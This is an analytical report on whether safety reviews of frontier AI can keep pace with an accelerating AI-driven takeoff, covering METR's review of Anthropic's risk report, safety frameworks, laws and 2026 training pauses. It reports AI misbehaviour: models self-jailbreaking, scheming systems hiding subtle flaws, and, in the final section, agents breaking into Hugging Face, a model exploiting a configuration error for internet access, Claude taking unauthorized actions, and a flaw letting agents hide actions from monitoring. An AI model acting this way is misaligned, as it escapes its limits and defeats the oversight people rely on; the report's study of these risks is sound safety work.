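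After eleven weeks inside the company, METR still could not settle whether the speed-up exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the private version of its report, put the speed-up just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and its final range was roughly 1.3 to 3. According to METR's assessment, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither its staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. For that reason, another month with the same evidence might not have helped.

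The narrower review of 20 October came out 67 days after the public version of Anthropic's report, so even a small review can take a long time to appear. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

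Some of these delays are avoidable. Four weeks passed between the cut-off date and the start of METR's assessment, though preparation had started well before that. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that the company began the process with METR earlier in the year, ETV Bharat reported. Anthropic has separately promised to give outside evaluators permanent access, so they would not have to start from scratch each time. Removing the four weeks at the start and the week before publication would still leave METR's 78 days of work.

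### What more computation can shorten

Different kinds of effort shorten different parts of a review. Let $C$ be the weeks of testing that extra computation can speed up, $P$ the weeks of human work that extra people can share, and $K$ the weeks that depend on the calendar. If these parts follow one another, a review with $c$ times the computation and $p$ times the people takes

$$R = \frac{C}{c} + \frac{P}{p} + K.$$

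If an 11-week review consisted of three weeks of testing, six of human work and two tied to the calendar, ten times the computation would shorten it to 8.3 weeks. This split is invented, since METR hasn't published one. Tripling the staff as well would shorten the review to 4.3 weeks, but adding more of both could not bring it below the two weeks tied to the calendar.

Computation helps most with running known tests and with automated audits, in which one AI system questions another and looks for bad behaviour. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers tried AI agents on the model from Marks and colleagues' exercise. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. Four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of at least one success, so either the later attempts mostly repeated earlier ones or the pooling lost some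 of the right answers. Either way, the results did not improve in proportion to the computation used.

Scale does help find rare faults that occur at random. If a fault occurs on average once in a million hours of work, there is about a 5% chance ($e^{-3}$) of seeing none in three million hours, so reviewers who see none can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million hours. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That many agents could do three million hours of work in just over four days.

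But a checkpoint is supposed to come before the company deploys 30,000 agents on its real work, so reviewers would have to use simulated work, which a capable model may recognise as a test. A behaviour that appears only after a thousand hours of continuous work would still take six weeks to observe, however many copies run side by side, unless the model can work faster. The calculation also doesn't apply to a scheming system, because such a system doesn't misbehave at random.

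A person or an automated system also has to read the results. In August, Anthropic's monitoring systems covered more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, or roughly one case for every 4.5 million decisions. People could not read a useful fraction of a billion decisions, so this kind of filtering is unavoidable, but it means that their picture of the agents depends on which cases the monitors pass on.

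### What more people can shorten

More reviewers can read documents, interview staff and follow up on odd results in parallel. There is plenty to read. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) found almost all of the August report's 186 pages meaningfully new, even though he follows Anthropic closely.

The number of people who understand the system usually limits how quickly a review can be done. A larger team could have held all of METR's interviews in the same week. But according to METR's summary in Mowshowitz's post, it worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who it believed knew more about measuring the acceleration than anyone else at the company. Both met METR frequently and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data, and doubling the number of reviewers would have doubled the questions these two had to answer.

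Automation may change the supply of people able to carry out reviews. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes effects in both directions. If AI takes over routine coding and experiments, researchers could have more time for oversight, although companies may prefer to put them to work on capabilities. AI systems also leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's. But companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work. Even with plenty of money for reviews, a company could then have few people able to do them.

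### What has to wait

Some problems show up only in ordinary use. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not notice that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons were not running on conversations with contractors. The Next Web put the number of these conversations at 133 million. Two of METR's reviews came out during that time, but they concerned sabotage, so METR had no particular reason to check the filters. A longer review of the model would not have found the fault either, because it was in how Anthropic ran the model.

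Reviewers may also need tests that don't exist yet, since Anthropic's best tests of research ability have begun to saturate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported the same difficulty with public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

Building a harder test takes time partly because people have to take it first. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long human testers need for it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and its new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. If a task takes an expert a month, hiring ten experts gives a better average but still takes a month.

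AI can't take over this job yet. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This may change quickly, as many limits on AI's abilities have, but for now the hardest part of reviewing a new generation speeds up less than the research that produces that generation.

Developers can prepare tests in advance for abilities they expect, but unexpected abilities and faults are harder to prepare for. Conitzer points out that leading models have shown several new safety failures in the last two years that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. For example, reasoning models tended to "self-jailbreak", talking themselves out of their own restrictions. Reviewers can't write a test for such a failure until somebody has noticed it.

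Deliberation takes time as well. METR's view of the bottlenecks kept changing during its assessment, so a verdict reached halfway through might have been different. AI help with deliberation is weak too. Models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, a task loosely similar to judging whether a safety argument holds up.

### A shortest useful review

The evidence allows a rough estimate of how long a review needs to take. The figures below assume that reviewers already have access and staff, and that the parts of the review don't overlap.

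| Part of the review | Small step, tests ready | Ordinary new generation | New abilities, tests missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests and automated audits | 3 days | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Following up surprises, interviews, checking records | 1 week | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Building new tests | none | none | 6 weeks |
| Deliberation and corrections by the company | 4 days | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
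| Total | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 months |

The entries are judgements, but most are close to recorded cases. Marks and colleagues' teams needed up to three days to find a planted aim. Anthropic produced a revised sabotage report for Opus 4.6 within 20 days. METR's deep assessment took 11 weeks and ended without a safety verdict on the newest models. Testers were still finding dangerous abilities in GPT-4 after two months. Six weeks is therefore a reasonable central estimate for a well-prepared review, and anything from two weeks to four months is plausible.

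The low estimates are the least reliable because they assume that reviewers know what to look for. Nobody has shown that a two-week review, or one of any length, can rule out scheming in a system that is trying to hide it. Better tools for reading a model's internals could shorten the estimates in all three columns. Without them, even the right-hand estimates may be too short.

In the accelerating takeoff worked out earlier, the time available to review each new generation shrinks from 51 days to five. A six-week review fits only the first generation. A two-week review fits the first three and is about a day too long for the fourth. A four-month review fits none. If the pace instead stays constant at 3.3 months per step, two-week and six-week reviews fit every generation, and four-month reviews still fit none.

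At Anthropic's recent pace, reviewers could examine every new internal model only with the two-week review, which is adequate if each model is a small step beyond the last. If they waited for each tenfold step, they would have time even for a four-month review. A mixed schedule might work better, with two weeks for each model and a long review whenever the short one reveals something that existing tests can't explain.

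### When more time stops helping

All of these estimates assume that people can follow what they are reviewing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. AI systems that do research may widen this gap by producing more code, experiments and decisions than people can check, and by producing results that are harder to understand. More review time helps with the first problem but may not help with the second.

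Code review gives some early evidence about volume. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI research projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes each quarter. By the end of the study period, 17% of changes showed traces of AI use, and human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to roughly half their early 2024 level. Among contributors the researchers class as "fleet operators", the share of changes formally reviewed by another person fell from about 50% to under 30%.

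AI-written changes got less review than other changes, typically by eight percentage points. But the difference disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few very productive people seem to account for it. These are also public projects, and AI companies may review their own code more strictly.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-written changes get no review, and that people often steer the AI agent instead of checking its code independently.

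Less review has not clearly meant worse code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company with a "2x" mandate, tests whether lenient review let more faulty code through. Within a week of an AI-labelled change, its author submitted a bug fix 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But the author also submitted a new feature 4.8 points more often, which faulty code shouldn't cause. After adjustment, the difference between the two increases was 0.3 points, well within chance. People who submitted AI-written code were busier in general, with no sign of extra bug fixing beyond that.

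That is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs. But the study could not match fixes to the files they changed, and it counted only faults that the same author noticed and repaired within two weeks. It would miss subtle flaws that nobody noticed, which are the kind a scheming system would try to produce.

If there are too many decisions to review, people can slow the work or hire reviewers. Conitzer worries more that the decisions will be too deep for people to judge. He imagines an AI that thinks about the world in a fundamentally different way from people, and compares asking for human feedback on its decisions to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can have a useful opinion on whether to have dinner or go to the park first, but not on the move, even with a month to think it over.

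People disagree about whether humans would end up like the dog. Some think human intelligence is universal, meaning that people can eventually understand anything, even if slowly. Conitzer is less sure, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp intuitively, even though they can predict its experiments. An alien with a poor feel for ordinary mechanics might predict every experiment correctly and still never think of the wheel. Reviewers in that position could forecast a system's score on every test but overlook what it might do with its abilities.

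If intelligence is universal, reviewers always gain from more time, but they may need a lot of it. Suppose people need two weeks to understand the first new generation, and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Reviewing six generations would then take 126 weeks, almost two and a half years, and the sixth alone would take more than a year. If intelligence is not universal, no review would be long enough for people to understand the later generations. People would have to rely on AI systems to judge those generations, and could check the AI judges only on questions that people still understand.

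Reviewers can roughly gauge whether extra time is helping them understand a system. Before each follow-up test, they can write down what they expect the system to do and why, without consulting it or closely related models. If their predictions improve from week to week, the extra time is helping. If the predictions stop improving, or the reviewers can only repeat an AI's explanation, they have reached the point Conitzer warns about, and their approval has become a formality.

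## How often do today's safety rules and laws require a review?

A rule can require a review after a set rise in effective compute, at set intervals, or when an AI system reaches a set level of ability. In a faster takeoff, a compute-based rule produces the same number of reviews, but closer together. A calendar-based rule produces fewer reviews, spaced as far apart as before. An ability-based rule requires one review per threshold at any speed, if someone notices that a system has crossed it. AI companies' first safety frameworks relied heavily on compute, while later ones rely mostly on dates, product launches and ability.

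### Tests at every fourfold rise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

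If a company tests at every $m$-fold rise, six tenfold steps contain $6/\log_{10} m$ tests. The table gives that number and the gaps between tests, both in the accelerating takeoff of about seven months and at Anthropic's recent pace:

| Rule | Tests over six steps | First gap, seven-month takeoff | Last gap, seven-month takeoff | Gap at Anthropic's recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 20 | 28 days | 2 days | 2 months |
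| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | 10 | 53 days | 4 days | 4 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 8 | 66 days | 5 days | 5 months |

These numbers are reasonable by the standards of the contest model, which favoured six to 14 checkpoints for most plausible values of a tenfold step. The problem is the time between checkpoints, which would shrink to a few days by the end. The companies promised tests, which a team can run in days, rather than full reviews, but even tests would have to fit within that time.

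Anthropic's first policy was also designed to keep a dangerous ability from appearing between two tests. It set a warning threshold with a buffer, so that a model at the threshold would need at least a sixfold rise in effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. A model just below the threshold would be tested again after a fourfold rise, when it would still need at least a further 1.5-fold rise to reach that ability. At the start of the seven-month takeoff, a 1.5-fold rise takes about 18 days, and near the end it takes about one day. The method assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute, since a sudden jump could carry a model past the whole buffer.

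Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The company kept the fourfold rule but doubled the other interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently instead of testing more thoroughly or improving their methods. This is one of the few pieces of practical evidence about review frequency, and it comes from a period when progress was much slower than it is now.

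The companies then dropped the fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 revision tied testing to events, such as a new frontier model planned for release or an internal agent that substantially extends what its systems can do. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version relied on capability thresholds, with a safety review before the release of a model that has crossed one. For AI research capabilities, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use. Anthropic dropped its fourfold rule in its February 2026 rewrite.

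### A report every three to six months

Anthropic's policy now requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models in use on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. It includes every publicly available model, but includes an internal model only if Anthropic judges that it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. Any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

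The August report came out about six months after the first and used the full 30 days. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence. At the company's recent pace, a report at the slow end of the range covers about one tenfold step, the same amount as one checkpoint in the worked examples.

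Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed in public. The model may already be doing research when the company makes that judgement. In the seven-month takeoff, even if Anthropic made the judgement on the day each generation arrived, only the analyses of the first two new generations would be due before their successors appeared. Anthropic could publish its analysis of the third ten days after the fourth had started work.

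The policy lets Anthropic use a new model internally before any of these documents exist. The next Risk Report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Because this review happens after the model is in use, it can improve later decisions but isn't a checkpoint for that model.

Anthropic also keeps the power to stop development. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development continues. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern Anthropic, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are risky anyway.

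In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it doesn't help a reviewer who needed the old fourfold rule, which would at least have required reviews more often as research sped up.

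### Twice the earlier pace

The threshold that matters most for a takeoff concerns AI's own contribution to AI research. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes, or expects, capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI.
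- The rate is also twice the fastest that the company has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- AI's automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to accelerate further.

In the policy's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At twice that rate, it would rise 81-fold in a year. Anthropic notes that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate.

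The last condition dates from July 2026. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it. Progress continues at its old speed, although it would fall by half without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not count toward the threshold, since the trend might go on as before. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and Anthropic admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company could therefore depend on AI for most of its research, and need careful reviews of each new system, without reaching the threshold by this route.

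### Has Anthropic crossed it?

The answers differ partly because they cover different periods. METR called it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that those models had not. Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, relying on METR's estimate of progress up to October.

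The baselines also differ. METR's main comparison gives a pace 1.9 times the earlier one, but the threshold in Anthropic's policy is twice the *fastest* sustained pace. If Anthropic's best stretch before AI's help was 20% faster than the period METR used, 1.9 times the earlier pace would be only about 1.6 times the best one. METR's published figure is therefore weaker evidence that the threshold was crossed than it first appears. The conclusion could still be right, since METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

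Zinner compared successive versions of the documents for Anthropic's public share offering and found that the company's position changed within about two weeks. In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

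Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. The policy's words "observe or expect" allow a determination based on a forecast.

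Such a determination lets a company hold its review before it has proof that progress has sped up. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is over and the resulting models may be building their successors. A company that waits for proof will therefore review late, and in an accelerating takeoff, more progress happens in each month of delay than in the one before.

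Outsiders can't check the forecast because they haven't seen it. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that redactions kept it from discussing. Zinner found that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. A company selling shares may benefit from a reputation for rapid progress, but misleading investors carries legal penalties, and this admission creates extra work for the company. I would give the determination substantial weight as evidence of what Anthropic expects, but less as evidence of how fast it is already progressing. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish said his promised analysis will include where the company stands against its policy.

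A larger difficulty is that other companies could cross a similar threshold without anyone outside knowing. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much computation goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements began as AI's ideas. It also notes that no company has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda. Without regular reporting of such figures, an ability-based rule depends on each company's willingness to check whether its systems have crossed the threshold.

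### What crossing the threshold requires

Anthropic plans five kinds of work at this point. It will fund ambitious security projects to protect its models against the world's best-resourced attackers. It will log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It will assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by studying the model's internals and testing whether its audits can be fooled. It will try to search for ways around its safeguards more effectively than all outside bounty hunters combined. It will report on all this in its Risk Reports, with at least one qualified outside reviewer.

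None of this requires an extra review for each new generation. The reports still come every three to six months, and the threshold changes what they must contain. Constant monitoring suits a fast takeoff better than periodic reports do, but much of it depends on AI systems that people would also have to trust. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes on more of its research.

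The policy also has stricter duties for "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes cross the research threshold. When a heavily redacted Risk Report covers such a model, an outside reviewer must receive an almost complete version and publish an assessment, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days. METR's two reviews of the August report, which may not have been subject to this rule, appeared 67 and 83 days after the public version. Anthropic must also delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant rivals have made such arguments and it has not.

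Anthropic determined in November that its trend meets the threshold, but it has not designated any released model as highly capable, and its system card for Mythos 5.2 states that this model is not. The policy's wording therefore leaves it unclear whether the stricter duties have begun, though they would clearly apply once Anthropic judged that a particular model had crossed the threshold. The duty to delay also covers models that the company will "imminently develop", so its own forecast might be enough to trigger that duty, but only if no competitor is close behind.

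In a software-driven takeoff, this threshold would give people one early warning, while the systems are still close to human level, but require no further review as the gaps close. The seven-month example starts with software improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025, far more than double the old pace. A company would therefore cross the threshold before the takeoff began and could not cross it again. A series of thresholds, for instance at four, eight and 16 times the earlier pace, would keep requiring reviews as research sped up.

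In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a different rule that would require a developer to make a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that its system is safe enough) before continuing frontier training. This would be much closer to a checkpoint, because training would stop until the case was made and the developer would carry the burden of proof. The rule's effectiveness would depend on who judges the case, whether they have time to reject it, and what counts as training. A rule tied to training runs would miss improvements that come from better tools.

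### Intervals in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Their frameworks must also explain how they review risks when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. That review is well timed, but the developers conduct it themselves.

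New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish a framework and review it yearly. It also requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Signatories assess a model before they put it on the European market and, with some exceptions, update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They also define their own trigger points for lighter tests, such as a date, an amount of training computation or a stage of development. A model that a company keeps for its own research may fall outside much of this, because the main duties apply to models on the market.

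How many of these reviews fall within the seven-month takeoff depends on where the dates happen to land:

| Requirement | Interval | Reviews in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of risks from internal use (California) | 3 months | 2 or 3 |
| Risk Report (Anthropic's policy) | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 3 |
| Updated model report (EU code) | 6 months | 1 or 2 |
| Review of the safety framework (California, New York) | 12 months | 0 or 1 |
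| Audit (Illinois, from 2028) | 12 months | 0 or 1 |

If the date of an annual audit is unrelated to the start of the takeoff, there is a 44% chance that no audit happens before the takeoff ends. The chance that one falls during the first two tenfold steps, when the systems are easiest to understand, is 36%, and the chance that one falls during the last four is 20%. The auditor's verdict would come weeks after the audit.

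If the first quarterly summary came three months into the takeoff, it would cover a 15-fold gain in effective compute, and the second would cover a further 500-fold gain. Neither would strictly count as a checkpoint, because nobody has to approve a summary before the research continues.

The same intervals work much better in slower takeoffs. At a constant pace of 3.3 months per tenfold step, the takeoff lasts 20 months, long enough for six or seven quarterly summaries, or about one per generation. The 15-year takeoff, in which progress slows down, would allow 14 or 15 annual audits of six generations. The yearly intervals lawmakers chose are sensible for an industry that changes over years, but the law would need a way to shorten them when progress speeds up.

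The coverage thresholds in these laws also track growth in hardware better than growth in software. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$. Both count raw operations and don't adjust for better algorithms. In Forethought's spreadsheet, the first human-level system takes $10^{29}$ operations to train. Once software progress made training 1,000 times more efficient, developers could train an equally capable system with $10^{26}$, and any further gain would put such a system below California's threshold.

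The first Illinois audits may also come too late to matter, because they would begin during or after the takeoff if Cotra's or Todd's extrapolation is right.

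## What would it cost to slow a takeoff to the speed of review?

No current law or company policy routinely requires a developer to hold back the next generation until reviewers have reached a verdict on the previous one. A rule that did would lengthen the takeoff. The accelerating example, in which six tenfold steps take 6.8 months, gives an idea of how much.

### Adding the wait

If a successor can't go into use until the current system has passed its review, but work on the successor continues in the meantime, each step takes as long as the research or the review, whichever is longer. The first three steps already last more than a month, so one-month reviews lengthen only the last three, and the takeoff grows from 6.8 months to 8.4. Three-month reviews are longer than any of the original steps, so the six steps take 18 months. These totals don't include the review of the final system.

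Research would probably slow during each review, because the generation under review can't help with it. In the simple model, the previous generation does a tenth as much research, or about half as much if Forethought's median of 0.3 for $p$ is right. The table therefore also gives the length of the takeoff if research stops during each review. The true figure should lie between the two columns.

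| Review time | Research continues during reviews | Research stops during reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 7.0 months | 9.5 months |
| One month | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| Six weeks | 9.9 | 15 |
| Three months | 18 | 25 |
| Four months | 24 | 31 |

Once reviews take longer than the gaps between checkpoints, the number of checkpoints times the review time determines how long the takeoff lasts, almost regardless of how fast the software could improve. If $r$ were 2 instead of 1.25, the six steps would take under three months without reviews but still 18 months with three-month reviews. Three-month reviews limit progress to four tenfold steps a year, about twice Anthropic's recent pace, so even the slowed takeoff would be faster than anything METR has measured at the company.

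### Waiting periods that overlap

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a rule that looks much like this one, a "speed limit" on self-improvement (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

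The forecast delays from this rule are surprisingly short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated them with the AI Futures Project's model, assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to an AI model. The median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff. Lifland stresses that these are medians of wide distributions.

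Three-month reviews add 11 months in the worked example, mainly because they happen one after another. Overlapping the waiting periods can reduce the delay. If a new model arrives every month and each waits three months, research always uses three-month-old models, but a new one still becomes available every month. The drawback, as with Anthropic's overlapping training runs, is that by the time reviewers find a fault in one model, the next two may already have it.

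A delay also does little if other research continues. In Lifland's model, delaying one large training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A waiting period allows time for review but doesn't ensure that anyone reaches a verdict. Amodei's other proposals would add much of what is missing. He also wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, outside bodies to test models, and the government to have the power to block either step. Those measures would make the waiting period a checkpoint.

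### Where the time could come from

Some ways of making room for reviews have greater drawbacks than others. The table applies five of them to the accelerating takeoff, based on an ordinary review of six weeks. In every row except the first, research continues at full speed while reviewers work.

| Method | Example | Length of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stop research after every generation | Six six-week reviews | 15 months |
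| Take smaller steps | 12 half-size steps, two-week reviews | 8.2 months |
| Save long reviews for the most dangerous generations | Four-month reviews in the fourth and fifth steps, two weeks elsewhere | 13.9 months |
| Cap computation | A fifth of the chips, with six-week reviews | about 34 months |
| Let trusted models do half the review | Six three-week reviews | 7.5 months |

A full stop gives reviewers the clearest conditions because nothing changes while they work. But it can also create an overhang, like the moratorium on large training runs discussed earlier. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, restricting training computation leads to faster progress later only if progress can largely catch up to where it would have been and the restriction either ends suddenly or is evaded by developers. Each of the six stops in a series would end suddenly. In a software-driven takeoff,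 the overhang would consist mainly of improvements that developers had thought of during the stop.

Smaller steps save time only if the reviews get shorter too. If the 12 half-size steps each needed a six-week review, the takeoff would last almost 17 months. Two-week reviews suit small steps that reviewers already have tests for, but the hardest faults may be no easier to find in a small step. There would also be twice as many chances to make a mistake.

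Saving the long reviews for the generations where a failure would be irreversible puts the time where it is most useful, and adds ten months less delay than giving every generation a four-month review. But those are also the generations where a long review adds the most delay. A four-month review adds only 1.3 months to the first step, which lasts 2.7 months anyway, but adds 3.7 months to the last. People would also have to know which generation is the first that could do irreversible harm. If they guess one generation too late, the first system capable of such harm gets a two-week review.

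A company or country that is ahead could use its lead to make time for reviews. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones. If research continues during six-week reviews, the total delay is about three months, which fits within that lead. If research stops during them, the delay is more than eight months, which is longer than the lead. Three-month reviews also cause a delay longer than the lead.

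ChinaTalk argues that the lead is more durable than this subtraction suggests, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and copy proven American methods. It estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help, so slowing the leader would also slow its followers. This would cover most of the delay from three-month reviews, but only if followers really stalled when they had less to copy. A lead over China also doesn't protect a company from domestic rivals, which may be much closer behind.

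Caps on computation are easier to enforce than rules about what a model may do, since chips are physical and come from few suppliers. But capping the growth of computation wouldn't be enough. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that halving the growth of computation would halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but its model excludes a software-driven takeoff by assumption. In the worked example, progress accelerates even though computation doesn't grow.

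A cap would therefore have to take away chips that companies already use for research. In the simple model, research goes five times as slowly on a fifth of the chips, so the last gap grows from eight days to almost six weeks. The first gap grows from under three months to more than a year, though reviewers already had enough time there. A cap that tightened as AI improved would cause less unnecessary delay. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes an adjustable design, with a hard limit on a company's total research computation, a progressive tax below it, and a limit on single training runs as a safeguard against evasion. It advises against a complete pause because nobody knows exactly when the critical period will come, and pausing too early also postpones the evidence about its timing. The main practical weakness is that someone has to measure what the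 chips are doing, and Sarma and colleagues found that companies don't report this systematically.

Using trusted models as reviewers looks like the best tradeoff, because it shortens the reviews instead of lengthening the takeoff. But it works only for the parts of a review that AI can do well, and AI reviewers tend to share the blind spots of the systems they review. Conitzer objects more broadly that fully automating alignment research is almost a contradiction in terms, since the last alignment work people do would be creating the AI that takes over the research. He considers such automation better than nothing if self-improvement is going ahead anyway, but a "Hail Mary" as the main source of safety. His objection is weaker if the models only run tests and sort evidence while people still decide, though even then a three-week review in the last steps leaves people little time to check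 the models' work.

### What companies did in 2026

The year's pauses show what AI companies will do when something goes wrong, and for how long.

| Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
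| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

OpenAI's August pause came after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety. The largest run was delayed longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

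Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. This is closer to a checkpoint than to a pause of fixed length, because the work ends when the team meets the criteria. But Anthropic set the criteria and judged whether its teams had met them.

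OpenAI has resumed frontier AI training after an 11-day pause in September (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The pause came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and cut off internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, which had examined OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every such flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

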